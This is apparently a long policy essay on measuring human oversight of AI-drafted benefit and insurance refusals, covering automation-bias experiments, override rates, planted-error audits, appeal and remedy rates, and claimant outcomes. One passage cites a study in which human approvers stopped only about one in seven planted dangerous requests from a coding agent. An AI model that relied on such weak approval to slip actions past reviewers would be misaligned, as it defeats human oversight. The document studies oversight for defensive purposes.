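Experience doesn't reliably protect people from automation bias. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Adding an explanation can make the bias worse. In another experiment the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for invented patients, and they chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand.

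*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with more complicated results. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay, then used the results to train AI models to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" ones ignored both. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

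The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory generic AI as the fair one. Those without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared among those using the fair AI, while those using the generic AI discriminated against women. So human review did not stop the generic AI's bias from affecting applicants.

Yet even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and that people overrode the AI partly to suit their own prejudices. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Officials at a benefits agency could do the same if they believed their job was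 to keep spending down.

The most encouraging evidence comes from officials doing their real jobs. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (n = 4,681) among child protection workers who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Access to an algorithm's predictions reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the algorithm. Grimon and Mills calculate that the workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone, although the trial did not test full automation directly. The result may not carry over to officials who only sign off on a finished refusal, because they have less reason to think about the case than workers who use a prediction to make their own decision.

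Training may matter too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people from the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public. It also concludes that automation bias and algorithm aversion may need different remedies, and that reducing one doesn't automatically reduce the other. Because results vary this much, a monitor has to test the agency's own reviewers rather than rely on a catch rate from another experiment.

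### What override rates and review times miss

The easiest test is the override rate, the fraction of the software's proposals that reviewers reject. Spain's VioGén system assesses the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit cited by the EDPS found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could reflect excellent judgement if the system is right 95% of the time, but it could equally mean that officers rarely think about the recommendations.

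Suppose reviewers at the benefits agency reject 3.8% of draft refusals. The figure fits at least two very different agencies:

| | Good software, careful reviewers | Poor software, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft refusals that are wrong | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| Wrong drafts that reviewers stop | 60% | 14% |
| Override rate | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Refusals that are wrong when claimants get them | 2.6% | 24% |

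A high override rate doesn't prove good review either, since reviewers may reject useful advice, as the recruiters and bankers did. In *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, the ICO tells organisations to log each override and the reason for it. An outsider can then check whether the reasons refer to anything in the file, but the log doesn't record the errors that reviewers missed.

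Changes in how often reviewers disagree with the AI are more informative than the rate at any one time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether the rate falls as reviewers tire or as the work gets more complex. A monitor could test for fatigue by having the agency assign files in random order through the day, so that the software should be equally accurate in the morning and the afternoon. If reviewers then reject 13% of drafts in their first hour and 6% in their last, the change must come from the reviewers.

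Time per case has similar uses and faults. Mitchell and colleagues treat it as a warning if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if complex cases take no longer than simple ones. But a fast reviewer may be an expert, and a slow one may have left the file open while away from the desk. If an agency sets a minimum of five minutes per file, reviews will last five minutes whether or not people spend that time examining the file.

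The average time reviewers have for each file is harder to dispute. Suppose the agency's software drafts 28,750 refusals a quarter, and 40 reviewers each spend six hours a day on them for 60 days. That gives them about 30 minutes per file. If the agency cuts the team to eight, they have about six minutes per file. When a typical file takes 15 minutes to read, the smaller team can't be reading most of them in full.

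A more demanding test is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This helps prevent anchoring and shows how often the software changes their minds. For example, suppose officials decide 400 files unaided and then see the software's answers. In 100 of these files, the official decided to pay but the software's answer is to refuse. The officials stick to paying in 30 and switch to refusing in 70. The number of switches doesn't show whether they were right, so other officials who have seen neither answer re-decide the 70 files. They find that the claimant qualified in 45, which means the switch was wrong in those 45 files and right in the other 25.

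The unaided answers also show whether officials are losing their skills, which matters if the agency ever needs them to do the work without the software. Each official has to do the whole case, which takes time, so a busy agency will probably use the test on only a sample. People who know they are in the sample may try harder. The first judgement also isn't fully independent if the official reads an AI summary instead of the original file.

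### Planting errors

Airport security has long used a more direct test called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons or other threats into the X-ray images of bags at unpredictable intervals. Screeners have to react as if the threats were real, and they learn immediately whether they found or missed one. The EDPS recommends the method mainly to keep people alert. The airport can also measure what share of the threats screeners catch, because it knows how many it inserted.

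The method can also test other kinds of approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which paid testers stopped about one in seven planted dangerous requests, and fewer as their sessions lengthened.

At the benefits agency, an outside auditor could write files for fictional claimants who qualify, attach a draft refusal to each and mix them into the reviewers' normal work. With 500 planted files a quarter, about one in every 60 files a reviewer sees would be planted. If a reviewer signs a refusal, the auditor intercepts the letter, so no real claimant is at risk. If reviewers stop 300 of the 500 refusals, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. With only 50 planted files, the margin would be nearly 14 points, and a large fall in the catch rate could be due to chance.

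The result depends on which mistakes the auditor plants. A threat in an X-ray image is visible, but the mistake in a benefits file may be a missing doctor's letter or a wage that the tax office recorded twice. If the planted files contain only arithmetic slips, reviewers will seem to catch more mistakes than they do in real files. The auditor should therefore plant the kinds of mistakes that independent re-decision finds in real refusals, in about the same proportions, and update them when the software changes. New software may make errors that nobody has thought to plant, so even a good test can overstate the catch rate.

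Staff also learn to spot the tests. If every fictional claimant has a new account and no case history, reviewers will soon save their attention for files with those features. Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", warn that all such measures are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The tests are also a form of workplace surveillance. A manager could use missed errors to discipline staff, which would give them good reason to warn each other about the tests. Mitchell and colleagues would instead respond to a missed canary with a break, a change of task or retraining. The monitor can reduce the risk further by publishing results for the whole team and keeping individual scores from managers.

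The ICO lists a related option, "mystery shopping", in which someone gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. This could test whether reviewers give in to pressure as well as whether they notice mistakes. An auditor might have the software respond to an override by repeating its recommendation in more confident wording, then count how many reviewers withdraw the override.

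A catch rate also needs a partner, because a reviewer who rejected every refusal would catch 100% of the errors. The partner is the false-stop rate, the fraction of correct refusals that reviewers reject. The monitor can estimate it by having other officials re-decide the files that reviewers rejected. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the detection of AI errors as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell good from bad from how willing they are to object. Its standard measure of ability is

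d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-stop rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Someone who guesses scores zero. Suppose the catch rate falls from 60% to 14%:

| Reviewers | Catch rate | False-stop rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |
| Later, if they can't recognise errors | 14% | 5% | 0.6 |
| Later, if they are reluctant to object | 14% | 0.1% | 2.0 |

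In the middle row, officials object to correct refusals as often as before but miss most of the wrong ones, so they probably need training or more time. In the last row, they can still tell correct refusals from wrong ones but object only when they are certain. More training would do little for them, but it might help if the manager stopped disapproving of overrides.

### How much harm comes from weaker review

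The planted-error results can explain why the share of the benefits agency's refusals that were wrong rose from 10% to 24%. In the first quarter with the new software, reviewers caught 300 of 500 planted errors. After 14 quarters, they caught 70 of 500. The effective approval share fell from 60% to 14%, although an official still signed every refusal.

Let e be the fraction of the software's draft refusals that are wrong, and c the catch rate. Out of every draft, a fraction ec is wrong and stopped, and a fraction e(1 − c) is wrong and goes out. If reviewers never stop a correct refusal, the wrong share of the refusals that claimants receive is

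e(1 − c) ÷ (1 − ec)

The monitor gets the wrong share from independent re-decision and c from the planted errors, then uses the formula to calculate e, which is 21.7% at the start and 26.9% at the end. The agency issues 25,000 refusals in each of these quarters, which gives the following counts.

| | First quarter | After 14 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals the software drafts | 28,750 | 25,977 |
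| Wrong drafts | 6,250 | 6,977 |
| Wrong drafts that reviewers stop | 3,750 | 977 |
| Wrong refusals that go out | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Override rate | 13% | 3.8% |

The software has become somewhat worse, but a manager who looked only at the override rate would see reviewers objecting less than a third as often and might report that it had improved.

If e had stayed at 21.7% while the catch rate fell to 14%, about 19% of refusals would be wrong. That attributes roughly nine of the 14 points to weaker review and the other five to worse software. The split depends on which change comes first in the calculation. If the software had worsened while the catch rate stayed at 60%, only 13% of refusals would be wrong, which leaves 11 points for review. In either order, the lower catch rate accounts for most of the increase, so an agency that responded by buying better software would be addressing the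 smaller cause.

Leaving out false stops makes little difference here. If reviewers also rejected 5% of correct refusals in the first quarter, the wrong share would be 10.5% instead of 10%. A bigger uncertainty is whether planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If reviewers caught only 40% of the software's own mistakes in the first quarter, e would have been about 16%, and the software would have deteriorated much more than the table suggests.

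Human review stopped 3,750 of 6,250 wrong refusals in the first quarter, but only 977 of 6,977 after 14 quarters. The number that went out rose from 2,500 to 6,000.

### Approving every case or being able to step in

Since it would lose so little by dropping the signatures, the agency might reasonably ask whether officials should sign every refusal. Anthropic studied programmers and came to the view that being able to step in matters more than approving every action. Among its own staff, its programming tool's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. As with the override rate, the drop in interventions is reassuring only because Anthropic also measured success.

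There is a good case for this approach in benefits decisions. Officials who don't have to sign 28,750 drafts could look for patterns across thousands of them, such as a sudden rise in refusals for people with irregular wages. Gaube and colleagues describe this as a separate layer of oversight, in which people watch combined results over days or weeks and change the system to prevent future harm. They would judge any form of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and by that standard a signature is useful only if it helps do so.

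Suppose a software update misreads irregular wages and causes 40 wrong refusals a day, or 3,600 over a 90-day quarter. If no reviewer reported the pattern, reviewers who catch 14% of errors would let 3,096 through, and reviewers who catch 60% would let 1,440 through. A monitoring team that noticed the fault after 12 days and took another six to stop it would limit the total to 720. Monitoring would result in fewer wrong refusals than the 60% reviewers as long as the team stopped the fault in less than 36 days.

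Reading individual files is better than monitoring totals for catching isolated mistakes. If a scanner drops one page of one claimant's file, the totals look normal, and only someone who reads the file can notice. Checking a random sample of finished decisions won't help most of these claimants because, as the EDPS points out, such checks come after the decision has taken effect, and people outside the sample get no review.

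The software could refer doubtful cases to officials. Anthropic found that its programming tool paused for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The EDPS warns against relying on this, because a system may not detect that a case is beyond it, or may have no way to hand it over. The agency would have to measure how many of the wrong drafts the software refers. If it refers 5,000 drafts a quarter, including 3,000 of the 6,250 wrong ones in the first quarter, officials have almost six times as long for each file. If they then catch 90% of the errors they see, they stop 2,700 wrong refusals. That is far more than the tired reviewers stopped at the end, but fewer than the 3,750 the original reviewers stopped by checking every draft.

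An agency that moves from approval to monitoring therefore needs new tests. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitors must have the right information, notice the warning signs, interpret them correctly, have the authority and skill to act, and have an action available that would work. An auditor can test these conditions together by planting a fault in the software instead of a single error. In a copy of the system that sends no letters, the auditor could make the software misread one kind of income and record how long the monitors take to notice and to get permission to act, and how many fictional claimants the software refuses in the meantime. Repeating the drill with different faults would show what share of them the monitors catch and how long they typically take to stop one.

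The drill has to include stopping the software. If the agency has no staff who can decide claims without it, switching it off would leave every claimant waiting for money, so even a monitor with full authority might sensibly leave a faulty system running.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI, just as they learned how much to trust search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an AI agent through a long series of actions, and that the technology may change faster than people can adjust. Neither side has data on benefits officials. Repeated tests would settle the question for one agency at a time. If the catch rate dipped after the software arrived and then recovered, that would be evidence that the agency's officials had adapted.

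## Measuring whether appeals put mistakes right

When a wrong refusal gets past the benefits agency's reviewers, the claimant can appeal. But an appeal corrects the mistake only if the claimant gets through a series of stages. Many people drop out before anyone counts them, so each stage needs its own measure.

| Stage | Measure |
|---|---|
| Being told | Share of refused claimants who get a correct notice on time |
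| Understanding why | Share who can explain the reason and what evidence might change the result |
| Filing | Appeal rate, especially among people the agency wrongly refused |
| Getting the evidence | Share of appellants who get their full file in time to use it |
| Being heard by someone independent | Share of appeals that go to someone outside the department that refused the claim |
| Winning | Overturn rate, and how often two panels agree when they decide the same appeals |
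| Receiving the remedy | Share of winners who get all their money within 30 days |
| Having the rule fixed | Share of other people affected by the same fault whose cases the agency reopens |

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes five ways a challenge to an algorithmic decision can fail, at successive stages. People may get no reason for the decision, a reason but no evidence they can check, evidence but nowhere to take it, a hearing without clear standards, or a ruling that nobody carries out. Stewart argues that research and regulation concentrate on the missing reason and neglect the other four.

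### Getting as far as an appeal

An agency's records may show that it sent a letter, but not that the claimant received it or that the letter was accurate. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which runs the main US food aid programme, publishes a broader check. For cases in which a state denied, stopped or suspended a household's benefits, it checks whether the decision was accurate, officials followed procedure, the household got a clear and accurate notice, and the state acted on time. In fiscal year 2023, 44.5% of these cases had at least one fault, up from 23% in 2016. This figure counts a late letter the same as a mistaken denial, so it doesn't show how many decisions were wrong. A monitor should publish the four results separately.

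To measure whether refused claimants understand their decisions, an interviewer can ask them why the agency turned them down and what document might change the result, then check their answers against the files. If 450 of 500 people got the letter but only 200 can answer both questions correctly, the main problem is the letter's wording.

Many people who understand a refusal still don't appeal. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports a 2025 survey of 4,589 working-age adults with private insurance. One in five said an insurer had refused to cover care that a doctor recommended for them or a family member in the past year. Only about half of those people appealed. Many of the others thought it would make no difference, doubted they had the right, or didn't know whom to contact. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers*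 (Gupta et al., 2024) reports that over half of the people who didn't challenge an unexpected medical bill were unsure that they could. A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that people accept an institution's decisions.

### What it takes to contest a decision

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving people enough information to demand that an institution revoke its decision. They distinguish it from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. Suppose an agency tells a claimant in a refusal letter that she would have qualified if her wages had been $200 a month lower. That is useful recourse if the agency has her wages right, but if the tax office recorded one payslip twice, she needs to see the record to contest the decision.

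Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, find a related weakness in standard methods of explaining AI decisions. These methods show how a result depends on the inputs, so they can reveal that a model gives strange results for people similar to the claimant. But a mistake in a similar person's case doesn't prove that the decision about the claimant was wrong.

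They identify three kinds of evidence that should, by an institution's own standards, lead it to reverse a decision: incorrect data, such as the payslip that appears twice; evidence that the system left out and that outweighs the rest, such as a doctor's letter; and disagreement among models that the data support equally well. Such disagreement matters most for predictions. If five equally accurate models disagree about whether a claimant is likely to commit fraud, her payments depend on which one the agency happened to buy. An ordinary entitlement calculation has a right answer, so disagreement there means only that some of the models are wrong.

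Stewart also looked at how much evidence matters in practice, using 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, of which 120 had ended. People who got evidence about how the system worked or how it had treated them succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%). Those who got none succeeded in one of 11 (9%), and that success came from public outcry and political pressure in California. Explanations made little visible difference. Among people with evidence, those with no explanation did as well as those with a detailed one. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

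Stewart acknowledges that the gap doesn't show that evidence caused the wins. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may order disclosure more readily when a case looks strong, and defendants often settle once damaging documents come out. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the people suing could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so "access" partly measures how well they had worked out their case. One person coded all the cases, and the paper's tables give both 11 and 13 as the number of finished cases that lacked evidence. A case counted as a success only if it ended in something like a court judgment or a settlement of at least $50,000, which is very different from an ordinary benefits appeal.

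The benefits agency could directly test the effect of giving claimants the evidence by sending the full file with the refusal letter to a random half of those refused, then comparing how many in each half appeal and win. Lawyers and judges would have no influence over who got the evidence.

Stewart also proposes letting people try a limited number of changes to their own case to see whether the result changes, as do Huang and Grote. Stewart would allow up to 50 changes, tested on the same version of the model that made the decision. A claimant who entered her payslip once and saw the refusal turn into an award would have a strong appeal. But she would have to suspect the payslip first, and Huang and Grote warn that this kind of explanation is an inefficient way to find data errors. So the file is more useful to most claimants than the testing tool, although the tool could help someone who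 has checked the file and still can't see why the agency refused.

### What a high overturn rate can mean

US health insurers publish some of the most detailed figures on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the US government funds for people on Medicare, its health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Doctors need the insurer's approval, or "prior authorization", before providing some treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

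Multiplying the two percentages shows that insurers reversed about 9% of their denials, or roughly 380,000. The data don't show whether the rest were right. If every denial that nobody appealed was correct, appeals fixed nearly all the mistakes. If those denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, insurers wrongly denied about 3.3 million requests and appeals fixed 11.5% of them. The share of mistakes that appeals fixed is probably somewhere between these two estimates, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

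The 11.5% is also far below the rate in a Commonwealth Fund survey, where half of people said they had appealed. That survey covered younger people with private insurance and relied on their memories. They may have forgotten minor denials or counted a complaint by phone as an appeal.

Some reversals reflect missing paperwork, so not every reversal means the original denial was a mistake. If a doctor requests therapy but forgets to attach an assessment, the insurer may reasonably refuse, then approve the treatment once the assessment arrives. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, made this point in June 2026 about government reports on denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. But physicians who re-examined earlier denials for HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the US health department, found cases in which the insurer had asked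 for more documents although the existing medical records were sufficient.

A monitor can separate these cases by recording whether the file changed between the refusal and the appeal. If it didn't, the two decision-makers judged the same evidence differently. If the claimant added a document, the monitor should check whether the agency already had it or could easily have requested it. For example, a refusal for a missing wage record is hard to defend if the agency could have got the record from the tax office in seconds.

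Overturn rates also differ greatly between treatments. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for stays in skilled nursing facilities, which help people recover after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. The contractor naviHealth handled half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. Insurers and contractors denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else.

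The pattern was different for more expensive care. Insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation. The overturn rate for rehabilitation ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. A rate of 14% could mean that the denials were accurate or that appeal staff rarely change anything. To find out which, someone outside the insurer would have to decide a sample of the same cases.

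### Why the 2025 figures don't show a trend

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025. The figure was 47% in Medicaid managed care, in which private plans cover people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace, where people buy their own insurance.

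The Medicare Advantage rates for 2024 (80.7%) and 2025 (67%) can't be compared directly. The 2024 figure covers all appeals to all insurers. The 2025 figure covers only the six largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, because insurers didn't have to publish appeal results for those. KFF also had to weight the insurers by membership because it didn't know how many appeals each one received.

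The weighting alone can make a large difference. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One receives 9,000 appeals and overturns 90% of the denials, and the other receives 1,000 and overturns 40%. Together they overturn 8,500 of 10,000 appealed denials, or 85%, but weighting their overturn rates by membership gives 65%. The real insurers also differ in how often patients appeal. In 2024, patients appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan and 19.9% at CVS Health.

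Insurers can leave the number of requests and the number of appeals out of the new reports. Without these counts, nobody can calculate an appeal rate, and an insurer that reports overturning 0% of denials doesn't have to reveal whether every appeal failed or nobody appealed. Denial rates are also hard to interpret. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance only 4.2%, but Elevance received three times as many requests per member, so each insurer issued about 13 denials per 100 members. A rule the US government proposed in 2026 would require insurers to report the counts, but not to break them down by type of treatment.

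A high overturn rate can also be a sign that appeals work well. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two markets have no such automatic medical review. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that insurers may review the first appeal more carefully when they expect an outside check, which would help explain the higher overturn rate in Medicare Advantage. The markets also cover different patients and treatments, so comparing them can't show how large this effect is.

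People with private insurance can request an outside review, but federal rules limit this right to denials based on medical necessity. The Commonwealth Fund cites research that put those at 5% of all denials. So a monitor should count how many refusals qualify for outside review, as well as how many receive it.

How much AI contributed to any of these denials is unknown. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, in which 84% used AI or machine learning for a broad range of tasks, including prior authorization. That figure doesn't show how many denials the software suggested. KFF Health News cites reporting by ProPublica and others that insurers used algorithms to deny claims quickly, apparently with little review. Patients have sued over specific algorithms, and those cases were still pending in May 2026.

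Medicare Advantage rules already require a health professional to review denials based on medical necessity. A bill in Congress would make insurers report how many requests they approve or deny using AI and similar technology. Until insurers report those numbers, no one can tell from the published figures whether AI caused a change in denials or appeals.

### Finding the mistakes nobody appeals

In the year when 24% of the benefits agency's refusals are wrong, the agency refuses 100,000 claims. Claimants appeal 10,000 of the refusals (an appeal rate of 10%), and the tribunal overturns 6,000 of those (an overturn rate of 60%).

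To estimate the errors among the other 90,000, the monitor has officials independently re-decide a random 1,000, and they find that 200 were wrong. At that rate, about 18,000 of the 90,000 were wrong, which brings the total number of people the agency wrongly refused to about 24,000.

remedy rate = wrong refusals put right ÷ all wrong refusals = 6,000 ÷ 24,000 = 25%

The sample has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, which puts the remedy rate somewhere between 23% and 28%.

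Both shortcuts would have given estimates that were far off. Applying the tribunal's 60% overturn rate to every refusal would give 60,000 wrong refusals, and assuming that people who don't appeal have no case would give 6,000. In this example, a quarter of the people the agency wrongly refused appealed, compared with about 5% of those it rightly refused. Claimants were fairly good at judging their own cases, but most of those with a good case still didn't appeal.

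Suppose the monitor made the same estimate in the baseline year, when 10% of refusals were wrong.

| | Baseline year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Successful appeals | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Overturn rate | 50% | 60% |
| All wrong refusals | 10,000 | 24,000 |
| Remedy rate | 40% | 25% |
| Wrong refusals left in place | 6,000 | 18,000 |

The number of people the agency wrongly refuses and never pays has tripled, yet it could truthfully announce that more people are appealing and more of them are winning.

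These calculations assume the tribunal is always right. To check, the monitor should also re-decide some of the appeals. If 10% of the 4,000 that the tribunal rejected deserved to win, there are 400 more wrong refusals, and the remedy rate barely changes. Missing paperwork affects the rate more. If 2,000 of the 6,000 successful appeals relied on documents that the agency could not have obtained earlier, those 2,000 refusals weren't errors, and the agency put right 4,000 of 22,000 wrong refusals, or 18%. The monitor should re-decide some successful appeals too, because a tribunal that granted every appeal would fix every mistake that reached it but also pay people who don't qualify.

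Re-decision can also miss mistakes, because officials who work only from the agency's file will repeat any mistake in it. If a claimant's payslip appears twice, the second official will also think the claimant's income is too high. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly distinguish a decision that fits the recorded information from one that fits the facts about the person. The officials should therefore phone the claimant and check important facts at their source, at least for part of the sample. This takes longer, but without it the 18,000 figure is likely to be too low.

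HHS OIG used this method in a 2022 report. Its reviewers checked a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of all such denials in 2019, and insurers reversed more than eight in ten of those, or about 6% of all denials. Even if every reversal corrected a real mistake, appeals corrected only about half of the mistakes. Because the sample was small, this upper limit could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. The true share was probably below the limit because some reversals will have reflected late paperwork.

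The United States also checks refusals of unemployment benefits. *Workers Denied* (2025), from NELP, a group that campaigns for workers' rights, describes how the Labor Department samples denied claims to assess whether state systems are working properly. In the department's specimen report for an imaginary state, 11.55% of 128 denials over insufficient earnings were improper, with a margin of nearly six percentage points either way, compared with 0.76% of 131 denials over how the person's job ended. The breakdown shows officials where to look, but samples of this size could easily miss a rise from 10% to 15%. The benefits agency's sample of 1,000 would detect it.

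### Paying the winners and correcting the fault

A successful appeal becomes a remedy only when the money or treatment arrives. If 600 of the agency's 6,000 successful appellants are still waiting for payment three months later, only 5,400 people have a remedy, and the rate is 22.5%. Waiting time should be counted from the refusal rather than the appeal decision, since the claimant's rent was due throughout.

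Short delays can matter too. People who appealed a denial of skilled nursing care typically waited six days for an answer, and 17% waited ten or more, according to AHCA/NCAL's *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*. AHCA/NCAL represents nursing homes, which earn money when insurers approve these stays, but the figures come from the inspector general. Six days is quick for a benefits tribunal, but a patient waiting in a hospital bed goes without needed rehabilitation during that time. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 28% of people whose insurer denied prior authorization said that a health problem got worse as a result.

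Fixing a faulty rule can help far more people than winning another appeal. Suppose the agency finds that 1,500 of the successful appeals involve payslips that the software counted twice. It can use the re-decided sample to estimate how many people had the same problem but never appealed. If double counting caused 60 of the 200 wrong refusals in the sample, it probably affected about 5,400 of the 90,000 people who did not appeal. If the agency corrects the software, then finds and pays these people without requiring them to appeal, the number of mistakes put right rises from 6,000 to 11,400, and the remedy rate from 25% to 47.5%.

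The monitor can measure this by recording the cause of each successful appeal, when the agency fixed it, and the share of other affected people the agency then contacted. If a fault is still leading to successful appeals a year after the agency learned of it, that is a bad sign, even if the tribunal is generous.

After its 2026 review, HHS OIG recommended that the agency that runs Medicare fix the problems in first reviews that were causing the 95% overturn rate. The agency did not explicitly agree or disagree. It gave the same response to a companion report's recommendation to regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of treatment and any contractor involved. HHS OIG's website lists that recommendation as open and unimplemented, with an update due on 7 December 2026. Without such data, the government can see that appeals keep succeeding but will struggle to trace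 them to a particular contractor or rule.

### When AI writes the appeal and AI judges it

AI tools can draft appeals from a patient's medical records, the insurance policy and clinical guidelines, and some are free. They could help people who gave up because they didn't know what to write or whom to contact. This would also change how the usual measures should be interpreted.

Suppose appeals to the benefits agency rise from 10,000 to 40,000 a year because AI makes them easy to write. Many of the new appeals are weak, but 12,000 of the 40,000 come from people the agency wrongly refused. If the tribunal hears them all and decides correctly, the overturn rate drops from 60% to 30% while the remedy rate doubles to 50%. A manager who looked only at the overturn rate might decide most appeals are now a waste of time and make them harder to file.

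Hearing all the appeals would be difficult. If the tribunal can still decide only 10,000 a year, 30,000 will be waiting after the first year, and someone who appeals then will wait three years. The agency would then have a good argument for letting AI judge appeals as well, because a fast AI decision could be much better for a claimant than a human one that comes after an eviction.

The main risk is that the appeal decision repeats the mistake in the first one. This could happen if both decisions use the same model, or if a different model works from the same faulty summary of the file. The monitor should record whether the two decisions share a model, a supplier or a source of data. It should also have people re-decide a random sample of the appeals that the AI rejected, using the original documents. If they would have granted 60 of 400, about 15% of the AI's rejections are wrong.

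Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas bar insurers from using AI as the sole decision-maker when they deny prior authorization or find care medically unnecessary, according to Stateline's *AI vs. AI*. The benefits agency could similarly let AI grant clear appeals but require a person to decide before any appeal is rejected. In the example, if AI granted 9,000 of the strongest appeals, 31,000 would still need a person. The agency would need more staff as well as more software, or reviewers would have too little time to do more than sign off.

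AI judges might also respond to how an appeal is written. An auditor could test this by writing two appeals from the facts of each of 200 fictional cases, one in a claimant's own plain words and one with a good AI tool. Both versions should get the same result. If the polished versions win 150 times and the plain ones 110 times, the judge is rewarding the writing, and claimants who can't get a good AI tool will lose appeals they should win. The same test would work on a human tribunal, which may have favoured people with lawyers for years.

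## Measuring how individual people fare

A claimant who wins an appeal and gets every dollar she was owed may still have lost her home while she waited. Because error rates and remedy rates only describe what an institution does, a monitor also has to track what happens to people over time, including people who never appealed.

### Which outcomes to record

Six outcomes cover most of the ways a benefits agency or an insurer can affect someone: income security, health, housing, time lost, control over one's own life, and how people judge their lives as a whole. Official frameworks already measure versions of these. *Counting What Counts* (2026), from the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes 31 indicators for governments to publish alongside GDP, and the OECD's *How's Life?* (2024) uses more than 80.

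The UK's Office for National Statistics publishes one of the most up-to-date sets of well-being measures. Its *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026) covers 59 measures, and its *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) updates seven of them every quarter. For the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) reports an October 2025 survey that asked adults about unpaid bills, food, rent and medical care.

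| Outcome | What to ask people who dealt with the agency | Nearest official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Income security | Did you pay all of last month's bills? | 16% of US adults did not (Federal Reserve) |
| Health | Did you go without treatment? | 26% of US adults skipped care in the past year because of cost (Federal Reserve) |
| Housing | Did you fall behind on rent or have to move? | 23% of US renters fell behind at some point in the past year (Federal Reserve) |
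| Time lost | How many hours did you spend on forms, calls and queues? | 59.3% of UK adults are satisfied with how they spend their time (ONS) |
| Control | When something was wrong, could you get it changed? | 63.8% of UK adults agree that they have no say in what the government does (ONS) |
| Life evaluation | How satisfied are you with your life, from 0 to 10? | The UK mean is 7.5, and 5.0% report low satisfaction (ONS) |

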